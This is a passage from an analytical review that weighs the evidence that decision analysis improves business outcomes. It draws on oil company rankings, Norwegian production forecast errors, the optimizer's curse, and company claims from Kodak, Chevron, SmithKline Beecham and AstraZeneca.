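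The factory survey's 1.5% estimate is based on about 51,000 observations and has a standard error of about half a percentage point. With 100 companies and equally noisy figures, the standard error would be about 11 points, far too large to detect a gain of 1.5%. The older capital budgeting studies are therefore evidence against a large, general benefit from sophisticated appraisal, but they provide almost no evidence for or against a benefit of one or two per cent.

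The factory results can't supply that missing evidence, because predictive analytics produces forecasts, while decision analysis uses forecasts to choose among options. A better estimate of next week's demand can improve a factory's output without anyone listing alternatives or putting a value on outcomes. Managers also learn within a week whether the estimate was right, and can correct the model. A board deciding whether to build a factory may wait ten years to find out whether it chose well, and few companies make enough such decisions to learn from them in the same way.

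## Do oil companies that use more decision analysis do better?

Macmillan ranked the oil companies operating in British waters by their use of decision analysis and found that those using more of its techniques tended to rank higher on several measures of success. But most of those measures also rise with a company's size. Norwegian researchers have since tested how good the forecasts that go into these analyses are.

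### Ranking the British operators

Macmillan approached all 31 companies that operated oil and gas fields in British waters in March 1998, and 27 agreed to take part. Her interviews usually lasted about two hours and covered the techniques each company used worldwide. Mergers then reduced the 27 companies to 20, and she went back to the merged companies to ask what had changed.

She scored each company on 14 items, giving two points for routine use and one for partial use, so the maximum score was 28. Some items were basic, such as discounting cash flows or counting the cost of abandoning a field. Others were more advanced, such as using Monte Carlo simulation to estimate reserves or allowing for the company's attitude to risk. A few concerned how a company supported the techniques, such as whether its staff shared a definition of risk.

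The companies' total scores ranged from 3 to 17. Eighteen of the 20 companies got full marks on the three most basic items, and none used simulation for the economics of fields already in production, so most of the differences in rank came from the other ten items. Fourteen companies tied with at least one other, and Macmillan broke the ties using interview material that she did not have for every company. For instance, she ranked one of the two top scorers first because it had made its decision software available to the whole company.

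The score measures how many techniques a company used, not how well it used them. One interviewee had found that changing the assumed links between a simulation's inputs could easily alter the estimate of recoverable oil by 20% "without violating anything", and added that colleagues were competing for the same funds. A company whose staff often adjusted estimates this way would still get full marks for simulation.

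Macmillan then ranked the companies on seven performance measures and calculated the rank correlation between each of these rankings and the ranking by technique. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Measure | Rank correlation | Companies | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved reserves | 0.70 | 14 | Yes |
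| Estimated value of UK oil and gas assets | 0.66 | 16 | Yes |
| Ranking by the broker Prudential Securities | 0.60 | 9 | Yes |
| Market capitalization | 0.54 | 13 | Yes |
| Number of employees | 0.38 | 17 | No |
| Price-earnings ratio | 0.30 | 13 | No |
| Return on equity | 0.25 | 17 | No |

These tests were only for a positive link. In a test for a link in either direction, the results for market capitalization and the broker's ranking would fall just short of significance.

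### Success or size?

Three of the four significant measures mostly track size. A company with many fields will have large reserves, valuable assets and a high market value, whether or not it chose its wells wisely. Macmillan uses proved reserves both as a proxy for size and as a sign of good recent decisions. If large companies also use more techniques, size could explain both rankings, as in Kim's study of capital budgeting. The mergers may have made this problem worse, because a merged company is larger than either of the companies that formed it and, if it kept the techniques of both, would move up both rankings without making better decisions.

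Return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' capital) does not automatically rise with company size, and it correlates only weakly with the use of decision analysis, at 0.25. This isn't strong evidence against decision analysis, because with 17 companies, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.65.

Macmillan explains the weak result by pointing out that oil investments can take up to 15 years to pay back. Returns in 1998, the year she used, therefore reflect decisions made before most of these companies used the techniques routinely. Recent investments even lower returns at first, because they add to capital before they earn anything. This is a fair point, but it weakens the favourable results too, because a company's proved reserves in the late 1990s included fields it had found and approved many years before. The argument also fits the price-earnings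 ratio badly. Macmillan chose that ratio as a sign of the market's confidence in a company's future, but then attributed its weak correlation to past decisions.

Her better reply is that the broker's ranking, which combines nine measures including the cost of finding oil, production costs and returns, does not depend on size. Her published rankings allow a rough check. Eight of the broker's nine companies also appear in the ranking by reserves, and the two rankings of these eight have a correlation of about 0.52, so the broker did tend to rank larger companies higher. But even after allowing for reserves, the correlation between the broker's ranking and the use of decision analysis is about 0.64. That supports Macmillan, although a correlation of this size among eight companies could easily be chance.

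Companies may also use decision analysis because they are already successful and can afford it. Macmillan accepts that her study cannot rule this out, yet she later writes that it provides evidence that decision analysis "contributes positively to organisational performance", which is a stronger claim than a correlation can support. She considered running an experiment but judged it impossible because no oil company would let a researcher decide at random whether it could use decision analysis. Her study is still some of the most direct evidence available, and it slightly favours the method. However, the results would be much the same if large companies simply bought more of everything, including analysis.

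### How good are the forecasts?

A company that wants to develop an oil field in Norwegian waters must send the regulator a forecast of the field's yearly production. The forecast includes a mean, a low estimate (the P10, here meaning that production has a 10% chance of being lower) and a high estimate (the P90). Production should therefore fall between the low and high estimates at eight fields in ten. The company uses essentially the same forecast to decide whether the field is worth developing. The forecasts are confidential, but the regulator let researchers compare them with actual production on condition that they named no fields or companies.

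*Production Forecasting* (2020), by Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues, examined the first four years of production from 32 fields. 84% of the fields produced less than the mean forecast, and about 30% produced less than half of it. The low estimate was too high for 59% of the fields, whereas a well-calibrated one would have been too high for 10%. Only 31% of the fields ended up between the low and high estimates. Late starts do not explain these shortfalls, because the researchers counted from the year each field actually began producing.

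A larger study gives a milder version of the same result. *Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts* (Nesvold and Bratvold, 2022) covers 71 fields that started between 1995 and 2020, including some whose forecasts the earlier study had discarded because of errors in the records. After four years, production was below the mean forecast at almost 70% of the fields, below the low estimate at about 40%, and inside the range at about half. Production over the first five years was about 20% below forecast. Equinor, the largest operator in Norwegian waters, paid for the study but is unlikely to have wanted this result.

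The average shortfall disappears after about ten years. But by then the companies have abandoned some of the disappointing fields and invested more in the good ones, so the projects are no longer the ones they approved. Discounting also makes early production matter most to a field's value. A companion paper, *Field Features Do Not Explain Greenfield Production Forecasting Bias* (Nesvold and Bratvold, 2022), discounted each field's production at 8.5% a year. Over the first four years, the fields delivered on average 76% of the discounted volume in the forecasts, or 69% when late starts are included.

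A shortfall of this size can make a profitable project unprofitable. Suppose a field's forecast revenue is worth 1,000 million today, with 600 million of it from the first four years, and its costs are worth 850 million, so the forecast NPV is 150 million. If the field loses 24% of the early revenue and never makes it up, the NPV falls to 6 million. If it loses 31%, the NPV falls to −36 million.

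Oil companies have put a lot of work into forecasting uncertainty over this period, and the number of papers published on the subject each year grew more than sixfold between 1995 and 2017, according to Bratvold and colleagues. The forecasts showed no lasting improvement. The smoothed average shortfall fell from about 51% for fields approved in 1996 to zero for fields approved in 2008, but was back to about 51% by 2017. The end of this trend is less reliable, because the newest fields had only one to three years of production, and the first years tend to be the worst. But Nesvold and Bratvold compared fields after four full years of production and also found that the forecasts had become more optimistic over time.

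These results may partly reflect poor use of the methods. Bratvold and colleagues suspect that many companies worked out a single base case and then added a low and a high figure. The regulator's early guidelines also did not specify which probabilities the low and high estimates should represent, so some companies may never have intended an 80% range. In Britain, Macmillan found that nearly every company simulated the size of its prospects, but most then used a single reserves figure to calculate what the field would be worth. A company can therefore own the software and score well on techniques even if the people who approve the investment never see the uncertainty.

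### How much of the shortfall could selection produce?

Bratvold and colleagues attribute the shortfall to honest over-optimism and to deliberate exaggeration by people who want their projects approved. They reject bad luck because errors from luck should average about zero. That would be true across all the fields a company considers, but the Norwegian records cover only approved fields. Because of the optimizer's curse, approved fields should fall short on average even if nobody is optimistic or dishonest.

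A simple example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the fields that a company considers would produce 100 units each on average in their early years, with a standard deviation of 30. The company's forecasts are right on average, and their errors also have a standard deviation of 30. The forecasts then have a standard deviation of √(30² + 30²), or about 42. If the company approves the half with the highest forecasts, and everything follows a bell curve, the approved fields have an average forecast of

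100 + 0.80 × 42 ≈ 134 units.

Half of the excess over 100 is forecasting error, so the approved fields produce an average of about 117 units, 13% below forecast. Three-quarters of them produce less than forecast.

The size of the effect depends on how selective the company is. The shortfall rises to about 17% if the company approves only the best quarter of its candidates, and falls to 4% if it approves nine in ten. Companies choose fields by expected profit, which depends on costs and prices as well as production. If costs and prices vary as much as the production forecasts do, the 13% shortfall falls to about 10%. Selection could therefore account for most of the 20% shortfall in Norway or very little of it. To find out, researchers would need the forecasts for fields that companies considered and turned down.

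However, selection cannot explain why the ranges were so narrow. If the company in the example approves half of its candidates and gives well-calibrated 80% ranges, 19% of the approved fields will fall below the low estimate, 1% will rise above the high one, and 80% will still be inside the range. Even if it approves only a quarter, about 70% will be inside. In the Norwegian records, 31% of fields were inside the range in the smaller study and about half in the larger one. About 10% of the fields in the smaller study also beat their high estimates, which selection should have made rare. The companies were overconfident, even if they were less optimistic than the average shortfall suggests.

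Bratvold and colleagues see a hint that forecasts were exaggerated, because shortfalls were larger for fields approved in the years after a low oil price, when a project would need a higher production forecast to look profitable. But selection would produce the same pattern, because only fields with very high forecasts are approved when prices are low, and more of those forecasts will be overestimates. The link may also be due to chance. The researchers compared the price with a smoothed trend in shortfalls, and two smooth series can easily move together by chance over 22 years. In the larger set of fields, Nesvold and Bratvold found that the oil price two years before approval did not help predict a field's shortfall.

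### Correcting forecasts with past errors

A company could use its past forecast errors to correct new forecasts, whatever caused the errors. Nesvold and Bratvold tried this in two ways. In one, they multiplied each company's mean forecast by a factor calculated from the results of other fields. For the second to fifth years of production, the factor was between 0.7 and 0.9. They set the new low estimate at about 0.3 times the original mean and the new high estimate at 1.1 to 1.3 times that mean, a much wider range than most companies had given.

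The other, cruder method was to average the production histories of 19 abandoned Norwegian fields, giving more weight to fields of similar size, and scale the resulting curve to the total oil the company expected to recover. This is a form of reference class forecasting, which predicts a project's result from those of similar past projects. The method ignored everything the company's engineers had worked out about how fast the oil would flow.

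Both methods removed nearly all of the average optimism and overconfidence when tested on fields the researchers had not used to calculate the factors. The crude curve did much better than the companies' own forecasts, and the corrected forecasts did only slightly better than the curve. Including the companies' low and high estimates in the correction made almost no difference, so these estimates of uncertainty, which distinguish a probabilistic forecast from an ordinary one, seem to have contained very little useful information.

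The curve was about right on average, even though it relies on the companies' own estimates of the total oil to be recovered. The companies therefore seem to have overestimated mainly how quickly they would recover the oil, rather than how much they would recover. This makes it less likely that they were simply picking fields whose reserves they had overestimated, although they may still have picked fields with unrealistic schedules.

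A company forecasting a new field can only learn from older ones. To imitate this, Nesvold and Bratvold calculated the factors from fields that started by 2013 and applied them to fields that started later. The corrected ranges were much better than the originals, but the forecasts were still too optimistic because the bias had grown. A company that used this method would have to keep updating its factors, which would always be a few years out of date.

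Nesvold and Bratvold argue that unbiased forecasts would have led companies to choose different projects or designs. They show that the forecasts can be improved, but they don't show that any choice would have changed. One obstacle is that nobody can tell in advance which forecasts are the worst. Nesvold and Bratvold tested 16 features of the fields, including size, water depth, geological complexity and the number of test wells, and their statistical models predicted the shortfalls no better than the overall average. A correction must therefore cut every field's forecast by about the same percentage. That could stop a company from developing a field that barely looks profitable, but it would help little in choosing between two fields that both look good.

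Wider forecast ranges might affect how companies design fields more than which fields they choose to develop. Companies size their pipes and processing equipment to fit the forecast, so a field that turns out much better than expected may produce less than it could. A company that allowed for high outcomes might pay for some spare capacity, or for a design it could expand later. Whether this would be worth the cost depends on the field.

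### Do companies learn when they keep score?

Bratvold and colleagues contrast oil companies with weather forecasters, whose seven-day forecasts are now as accurate as their five-day forecasts were 22 years earlier. Weather forecasters quickly find out how accurate their forecasts were, as do factory managers who forecast weekly demand. By the time an oil company sees how a new field performs, the people who made the forecast have often moved to other jobs.

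Forecasts seem to be better where a company has more experience with the oil field. In 32 Norwegian redevelopments, which are new investments in fields already producing oil, production was 8.3% below the mean forecasts. These forecasts were still optimistic and overconfident, but less so than those for new fields, and they were slightly better where the company had more years of production data. This fits the idea that feedback helps, though a field whose wells are already running may just be easier to predict.

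Exploration gives much faster feedback than field development, since a well soon shows whether there is oil. Santos and Amoco both compared their exploration predictions with drilling results and reported that the predictions improved. Some companies also have an assurance team, a central group that reviews the estimates for every prospect so that a 25% chance means the same thing in each division. Both practices address the example company's problem of saying 25% when the true chance is 10%.

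Reports like these are encouraging, but they come from the companies themselves, which, as with other published cases, probably report successes more often than failures. Predictions can also improve because a company has moved to areas where the geology is better known. Reliably telling a true success rate of 35% from a predicted 25% would take roughly 150 wells.

The Norwegian records could be a better test than these reports or Macmillan's rankings. The regulator knows which company made each forecast. If it let researchers match the forecasts with the methods each company used, they could check whether companies that used more decision analysis, or tracked their past errors, made better forecasts for similar fields. If the regulator also held forecasts for the fields that companies turned down, they could measure how much of the shortfall comes from selection.

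## How far can companies' own estimates of the value of decision analysis be trusted?

A few companies have estimated how much money decision analysis earned them. The best-documented estimate is for the photography company Eastman Kodak. *The value of decision analysis at Eastman Kodak Company, 1990-1999* (Clemen and Kwit, 2001) estimated that the method contributed around a billion dollars over the decade. Such estimates are weak evidence of how much a company gained, because they usually come from the same models that recommended the decisions. They are better evidence that the analysis paid for itself, since it costs little compared with the sums at stake.

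### The Kodak billion

Clemen and Kwit were an outside academic and a company insider. Robert Clemen, of Duke University, had called it risky to ask whether decision analysis works, and Robert Kwit worked for Kodak. According to Keefer, Kirkwood and Corner's *Summary of Decision Analysis Applications in the Operations Research Literature, 1990−2001* (2002), they drew on informal records of 178 projects. The projects varied widely in size, length and type. Many never reached a full evaluation of fully developed options, because their scope was limited or they ended early, for instance when the client's focus changed.

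To value a decision analysis project, analysts usually take the expected value of the strategy the company chose and subtract the expected value of a baseline, such as carrying on with the existing plan. Unfinished projects lack one or both numbers, so the total across all projects depends on what the analysts assume about them. As an invented example, suppose 60 of 178 projects have complete figures, with an average gain of 6 million. Counting the other 118 as zero gives a total of 360 million, while giving them the same average gives 1,068 million. Zero is too low if an unfinished project still steered managers away from a bad idea. If analysts tended to finish the projects with the most at stake, the average is too high for the rest.

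Clemen and Kwit also report that decision analysis had nonfinancial benefits at Kodak, promoting careful thinking about strategies and alternatives, a better understanding of risk, and the use of systematic principles for making decisions. These may be the main benefits of the projects that ended without a full evaluation. But they are changes in how people thought, which may not have changed what the company decided.

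### Other companies' accounts

Krumm and Rolle (1992), two employees of the chemical company DuPont, describe in *Management and Application of Decision and Risk Analysis in Du Pont* how the company's business teams developed strategies and selected those with the greatest expected value to shareholders. They report that one business arrived at a strategy that "enhances value by $175 million". This figure is an estimate of the strategy's value, not money already earned, and it means little unless we know what the business would otherwise have done.

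The General Motors case has a different kind of baseline, the strategies proposed at the start. Kusnic and Owen described in 1992 how the carmaker tried to combine the views of several senior decision makers in one analysis. In their real but disguised example, every decision maker preferred the resulting strategy to any of the original ones. Such agreement is hard to achieve and suggests that the analysis changed the choice, but it doesn't show that the new strategy earned more. Keefer and colleagues mention no money figure in their summary of the case.

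Chevron's case rests on the performance of the whole company. In 2014 the Society of Decision Professionals, an association of practitioners, gave the oil company an award for the quality of its decisions. According to the citation, which the operations research society INFORMS printed in *Chevron receives inaugural Raiffa-Howard Award* (2014), this quality helped Chevron outperform its peers in total shareholder return over both five and ten years. But those peers were other oil companies, which differed from Chevron in much besides their use of decision analysis. The two periods also overlap, so if yearly results against the peer group were pure luck, a company would still be ahead over both about three times in eight.

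Chevron's own staff are more restrained. In INFORMS's *Operations research at Chevron* (2018), two employees describe a programme that began in 1991 and had more than 200 people dedicated to it. They don't put a money figure on the programme, but they credit Petro, a tool that helps Chevron choose which crude oil to buy and what to make from it, with about $10 billion over more than 30 years. At the company's rate of almost two million barrels a day, that is roughly 45 cents a barrel. Petro's value is probably easier to estimate, because refiners repeatedly make the same kinds of choices and soon see the prices. Chevron also requires decision analysis for every major capital project, so it has no comparable projects without it.

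### Why the calculated gain is almost never negative

Analysts recommend the option with the highest value in their model. If the baseline is one of the options, the recommended option cannot have a lower value than the baseline in that model. So if the company follows the recommendation, the calculated gain will be zero or more, even if the analysis made the decision worse.

The cautious company whose geologists overestimated the chance of oil would credit decision analysis with a gain of 7.5 million for each well that the analysis persuaded it to drill, although such a well loses 3 million on average. After 178 such wells, the company would have recorded a total gain of 1,335 million but probably lost about 534 million.

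The optimizer's curse inflates the estimated gain even when the estimates are right on average. A gain of $1 billion over 178 projects is $5.6 million each. Suppose each project compared the existing plan with three new strategies, and all four had the same true value. The highest of four unbiased estimates would then be 1.03 standard deviations too high on average, if their errors were independent. Errors with a standard deviation of about $5.5 million would therefore produce the whole $1 billion with no real improvement. For a strategy worth $100 million, that is an error of 5.5%, which is small compared with the errors in the Norwegian production forecasts. If only 60 projects had figures and they accounted for the whole $1 billion, the standard deviation would have to be about $16 million, which is still not unusual for a $100 million strategy.

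This doesn't show that Kodak's gain was imaginary. Errors shared by every strategy, such as a wrong forecast of total demand for film, would largely cancel out, and the options presumably differed in their real value. If the estimates were all equally reliable, including the one for the baseline, the real share of the gain is the fraction w in Smith and Winkler's correction. It depends on how much the options truly differ compared with the errors in estimating them:

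| Standard deviation of the errors | Real share of the gain | Real part of a reported billion |
|---|---|---|
| Half that of the true values | 80% | 800 million |
| Equal to that of the true values | 50% | 500 million |
| Twice that of the true values | 20% | 200 million |

A company with enough projects could get some idea of the real share by comparing what its chosen strategies earned with what it had forecast for them. With the four equal strategies, the chosen ones would earn an average of 5.6 million less than forecast, which is exactly the imaginary gain.

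### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the errors. Suppose a business's existing plan is worth 100 million and its managers are leaning towards a change worth 160 million. A few meetings without a model would have led them to a strategy worth 190 million, and decision analysis leads them to one worth 200 million. The analysis was therefore worth 10 million. A company would put its value at 40 million if it used the managers' initial preference as the baseline, and at 100 million if it used the existing plan.

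The existing plan is a convenient baseline because somebody has usually written it down. But companies often commission a major study because the existing plan is going badly, and they would have changed it anyway. A business that is losing money can show a large gain over its existing plan with almost any sensible strategy. A better baseline would be what managers say, before the study starts, they would do if they had to decide that day. Even that would credit the analysis with improvements they would have worked out by themselves in the following weeks.

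The Gas Research Institute, which funded research for the American natural gas industry, scored projects by expected benefit and used the ratio of benefit to cost to help divide its budget. Burnett and colleagues, in a 1993 account that Keefer and colleagues summarize, estimated that this approach had produced long-term benefits of tens of billions of dollars, and called the estimate conservative. Research that cuts the cost of gas across a whole country may well be worth that much, but the benefit of the scoring method is only the difference in value between the research it selected and the research the institute would have funded without it. SmithKline Beecham's estimate for its drug research has to be judged by the same comparison.

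Consultants sometimes use the opposite baseline, an ideal decision. Spetzler, Winter and Meyer (2024), in *Closing the Decision Quality Gap*, write that companies in some cases leave between half and three-quarters of a decision's potential value "on the table". If potential value means the modeled value of the best strategy, the optimizer's curse inflates it too, making the loss look larger than it is. Carl Spetzler heads Strategic Decisions Group, a consultancy that sells help closing this gap.

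### Which cases reach print

Keefer and colleagues found 86 applications of decision analysis in 16 journals over 12 years, 40 of them in *Interfaces*, which published both the Kodak and the DuPont papers. Few, if any, of the company cases they summarize show analysis making a decision worse. Such cases must exist, since forecasts are often wrong, but companies have little reason to publish them.

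Selection also happens within a company. Keefer and colleagues note that more than ten of DuPont's major businesses had used the method, and that its history there began with failures. The $175 million comes from one business. If a company estimated the gain in ten businesses, with errors whose standard deviation was $100 million, the highest estimate would average about $154 million even if none of the businesses had gained anything. The Kodak study is more informative here because it covers ten years of projects, including those that came to nothing.

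Prizes and case studies are a further source of bias, because the people who award and write them choose companies that are already doing well. *Building Decision Competency in Organizations* (Spetzler, 2007) claims that companies benefit from getting better at decisions, and supports this with the examples of two large corporations that had become very good at them. These examples give no information about companies that spent as much on training and gave up. Strategic Decisions Group also promotes an article on Chevron that Spetzler wrote with Larry Neal, who had recently retired as the oil company's manager of decision analysis. Both men know the programme well but have a stake in its reputation.

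### Why some of the gain is probably real

The best argument for taking these estimates seriously is that analysis is cheap compared with what is at stake in the decisions it informs. If each of Kodak's 178 projects cost 0.3 million, the invented figure used earlier, the total was about 53 million. Halving the estimated billion three times, once for the optimizer's curse, once for a generous baseline, and once for strategies that Kodak never carried out properly, leaves 125 million, which is still more than twice the cost.

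The same reasoning applies to Chevron. If its 200 specialists cost 250,000 each, the programme costs 50 million a year. A company that invests 20 billion a year would earn that back if analysis raised the value of its investments by 0.25 per cent. Such an improvement is plausible, but too small for any comparison of share returns to detect.

This argument assumes that the real gain is a reasonable fraction of the reported one. Discounting a positive number always leaves a positive number, so it cannot show that the analysis did nothing or did harm, as with the 178 wells. The argument is most convincing when the options differ in value by much more than the estimates could be wrong, as when one strategy keeps a failing plant open and another closes it. It is least convincing when a company chooses among several similar plans and reports the difference to the nearest million.

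Managers who pay for analysis have a reason to check whether it is worth the money, and they often know their business well enough to notice an absurd forecast. But they can't see what would have happened without the study either, and may settle for feeling more confident, like the executive with £200 million to allocate. Chevron kept paying for its programme for decades, but at Kodak, downsizing, transfers, promotions and retirements had cut the group of analysts to one person by 2001, the year the billion-dollar estimate appeared. Executives who believed that a small group was earning them 100 million a year would presumably have replaced the people who left. Some former members may have taken the methods to other jobs, and Keefer and colleagues note that some individuals at Kodak still used the techniques.

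A third defence is that analysis sometimes creates the winning option. The General Motors strategy did not exist when the discussions began, so the original proposals are a fair baseline unless someone would soon have thought of the same idea anyway. But the company usually knows least about a new option, so the estimate of that option's value needs the largest correction, and a gain that depends on it is less certain than one from a familiar alternative.

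### Kodak's decline

Kodak filed for bankruptcy in 2012, after digital photography had destroyed most of its film business. The bankruptcy alone does not show that the billion dollars was a fiction, or that decision analysis failed the company when it mattered most. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Lessons From Kodak’s Decline* rejects as a mischaracterization the popular story that Kodak's managers did not see digital photography coming. Kodak had built the first digital camera in 1975. *Kodak’s Surprisingly Long Journey* also describes managers who anticipated the change and invested in a broad range of alternatives, and it attributes the outcome partly to uncertainty, the cost of adjustment and luck.

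Neither Kodak's bankruptcy nor Chevron's share returns show whether decision analysis helped, because we don't know how either company would have done without it. Kodak could have made 178 somewhat better decisions and still lost its main market, and it might have failed sooner without them.

The decline does affect whether Kodak ever received the money. Much of the estimated value of a strategy chosen in 1998 might have come from expected sales in the 2000s. If the strategy was expected to beat the baseline by the same amount each year for ten years but did so for only five, its advantage would be worth about 38% less than estimated, at a discount rate of 10%. The choice could still have been right given what Kodak knew in 1998, but the company would have gained considerably less from it than its records showed.

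## Has portfolio decision analysis improved pharmaceutical research spending?

Drug companies divide their research budgets among dozens of projects, most of which will fail. Many companies use portfolio decision analysis, which applies decision analysis to all the competing projects at once. The best-known gain, $2.6 billion at SmithKline Beecham, is an estimate from a model, like Kodak's $1 billion. AstraZeneca has reported an actual rise in the share of its drug candidates that succeeded. Such evidence is rarer, but better decisions are only one possible reason for the rise.

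### How a company values its drugs

A new drug goes through laboratory and animal tests, three phases of trials in people, and a regulator's review. Phase I mainly tests safety, phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and phase III tests it on many more patients. The company can stop after any phase, so it should count the cost of each phase only in proportion to its chance of getting that far. This gives the risk-adjusted net present value (rNPV):

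rNPV = chance of approval × value of sales if approved − the sum, over all phases, of (chance of reaching the phase × cost of the phase),

with all the money discounted to today.

*Financing repurposed drugs for rare diseases* assumes success rates of 67% for everything up to the end of phase I, 53% for phase II, 69% for phase III and 94% for the regulator's review. Multiplied, these give a 23% chance of approval. Suppose, using invented amounts, that the four stages cost 10, 20, 60 and 5 million, and an approved drug would be worth 400 million. The expected value of sales is 92 million. The expected cost is 46 million, less than half the full cost of 95 million, because the company has only a 36% chance of paying for phase III. The rNPV is the difference, about 46 million.

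This figure depends heavily on the success rates. *Portfolio Management in New Drug Development* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2014) cites an estimate that about 80% of projects that enter phase II fail there. With a phase II success rate of 20% instead of 53%, the same drug has an rNPV of only 3 million. A company can therefore make a project look good or bad by choosing which past drugs to compare it with.

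When the budget is limited, the drug with the highest rNPV is not always the best one to fund. Suppose a company has 200 million to spend. Drug A would use all of it and has an rNPV of 300 million, or 1.5 million per million spent. Drug B would use 80 million and has an rNPV of 200 million, or 2.5 million per million spent. If the company funds B and puts the other 120 million into projects with the same rNPV per million as A, the total rNPV is 380 million. If it has no other projects worth funding, A is the better choice.

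*Value of agreement in decision analysis* (2020) describes how to extend this to many projects. The company ranks the projects by value per unit of cost and funds them in order until the money runs out. As with the geologists' estimates of the chance of oil, experts who disagree about a project need to settle their differences only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

A company also has to keep some money for drugs that will be ready for phase III later. *Awareness and use of quantitative decision-making methods in pharmaceutical development* (2022) describes a model for planning phase III budgets that accounts for these future drugs. In an illustrative example, this nearly doubled the return on the budget compared with designing the most valuable trial for each drug separately. The example shows that the budget can matter a great deal, but the gain was calculated in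 a model.

Companies may also want something other than the highest total value. *Project portfolio planning in the pharmaceutical industry* (Wiklund, Ytterstad and Miller, 2025) presents a model that calculates how many new projects a company should start each year in each disease area. The company can use it to maximize revenue within a budget or to minimize the cost of meeting a revenue target, and can require a minimum number of projects in each area. A company with such requirements may reasonably choose a portfolio with a lower rNPV, so a lower rNPV alone doesn't show that it chose badly.

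### SmithKline Beecham's new process

A lecture on HSTalks describes how SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline, used to choose its research projects. Each project's leader pitched it to one level of management after another, changing the pitch to satisfy each level, and could pick whichever analysis made the project look best. One manager said of this process that "figures can't lie, but liars can figure", according to a summary by R&D Today, a research-management website. Paul Sharpe and Tom Keelin described the process that replaced it in *Harvard Business Review* in 1998.

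Under the new process, each team had to propose four versions of its project: the current plan, a larger version, a smaller one, and a minimal one that closed the project but kept as much as possible of what the team had learned. A smaller version might develop a drug only as an injection and not as a pill. Senior managers reviewed the four versions before anyone had valued them, so they could not later reject an unwelcome result by asking for a different option. A separate team then used decision trees to value every version of every project by the same methods, and gave each project a high and a low value. The analysts proposed how to divide the budget only after the managers had debated these values and were satisfied with them.

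This process could improve spending in two ways. Standard valuations make it harder for a persuasive leader to win money for a weak project. The four versions also let the company move money between projects without cancelling any. In the lecture's example, a leader complains that a budget cut will lose $10 million of value, and the managers reply that the same money will create $15 million elsewhere.

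Menke (2013) reports in *Making R&D Portfolio Management More Effective* that the company estimated the gain at $2.6 billion in expected value, from an effort that cost several million dollars. R&D Today gives the gain as a threefold improvement in return on assets. Both figures are projections from the models used to recommend the new portfolio, so the same doubts apply to them as to Kodak's billion. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Product Development Optimizer's Curse* argues that the optimizer's curse leads drug companies in general to overvalue the compounds they pick for phase III.

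Unlike many company estimates, the SmithKline Beecham estimate had a documented baseline for every project, because each team had to include the current plan among its four versions. An error in the estimate of a drug's chance of success would also partly cancel out when the company compared two versions of that drug, but not when it moved money from one drug to another. The current plans may also be too low a baseline, as existing plans often are.

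Menke, a portfolio consultant who had worked with Strategic Decisions Group, acknowledges that it is "almost impossible" to attribute realized value, as opposed to expected value, accurately to portfolio management, because so much depends on how well other departments make and sell the product. He also compares share prices, and reports that drug companies with the best portfolio processes did better than the stock market and the rest of their industry. But successful companies can more easily afford such processes, and a few very successful drugs can raise a company's share price for years, regardless of how the company chose them.

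Menke also surveyed 44 organizations about 50 recommended practices, asking how often they used each one and how well. Menke multiplied the two answers to get a score out of 100%. The average score was below 50% for nearly half of the practices, even though Menke had sought out organizations with mature processes and the people who answered usually ran those processes. Many companies that say they use portfolio management may therefore be using only part of it.

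The industry's overall record is not encouraging, but it is hard to interpret. Ding and colleagues report that drug companies moved during the 1990s towards decision trees and real options analysis, which puts a value on being able to stop or change a project after each phase. Yet the number of new drugs approved has not kept pace with research spending since the 1950s. Drug research also became harder over that time, because regulators demanded larger trials and companies had already found many of the easier drugs. Better portfolio decisions might have slowed the decline in approvals per dollar without reversing it.

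### AstraZeneca's success rate

AstraZeneca's evidence comes from its drugs' actual results rather than a model's predictions. The company reviewed its projects from 2005 to 2010 to learn why so many had failed. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) reports that AstraZeneca had been getting more compounds into late-stage development than the industry average, but that they then failed more often. Around 2010, AstraZeneca introduced its "5R" framework, which asks whether a project has the right biological target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential.

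In 2018 AstraZeneca reported that its success rate from the nomination of a drug candidate to the end of phase III had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. If better choices caused this improvement, they were very valuable, because a company with the higher rate needs about five candidates for each success instead of 25. IQVIA's *Enhancing the efficiency of pharma R&D* reports that, in its modelling, raising success rates is usually the best opportunity to make drug research more efficient.

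Regression to the mean probably explains only a small part of the rise. A company that reforms after an unusually bad period will tend to improve anyway, and Senchaudhuri notes in *Maximizing Preclinical Knowledge for Optimal R&D* that AstraZeneca had been below the industry average in every phase of trials except phase I. But the industry average for the whole path was only 6%, according to PharmaTimes' *What goes up…*, so a return to that average would account for 2 of the 15 percentage points.

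Luck may have contributed more. Ding and colleagues note that drugs take 4 to 16 years to develop, so few candidates could go from nomination to the end of phase III within a five-year period. Analysts therefore usually calculate the success rate for each phase in the period and multiply the rates together. A company with a 45% success rate at each of four steps has an overall rate of 4%, while a 66% rate at each step gives 19%. The last step may include very few projects. If eight out of ten phase III projects succeed instead of five, the overall rate rises by 60%.

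The timing also limits how much of the rise the framework could have caused. Most drugs that finished phase III between 2012 and 2016 must have been nominated before the framework existed. The framework may have helped AstraZeneca decide which of them to keep developing, but it cannot have improved the original choice of targets.

A company can also raise its success rate by starting fewer projects. If it nominates 100 candidates and 4% succeed, it gets four drugs. If it nominates only the best 20 and 19% succeed, it still gets about four and saves the cost of 80 failures. That would be an improvement, but a company that raises its success rate by avoiding risky projects that could have been very valuable may be worse off, like the oil company that drills only its best prospects. In Timmerman Report's *What if you can't pick winners in R&D* (2024), a drug-company executive suggests that rivals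 avoid risky early projects because their leaders fear for their careers if too many fail. Publishing success rates could add to that pressure.

The mix of projects matters for the same reason. BioCentury points out that AstraZeneca's figures cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and argues that novel biology would be a better test. Suppose 3% of candidates against novel targets succeed, compared with 12% against established targets. A company that cut the novel share of its candidates from 80% to 30% would raise its overall success rate from 4.8% to 9.3% without getting better at developing either kind. To rule this out, AstraZeneca would have to compare success rates for similar targets and diseases before and after the change.

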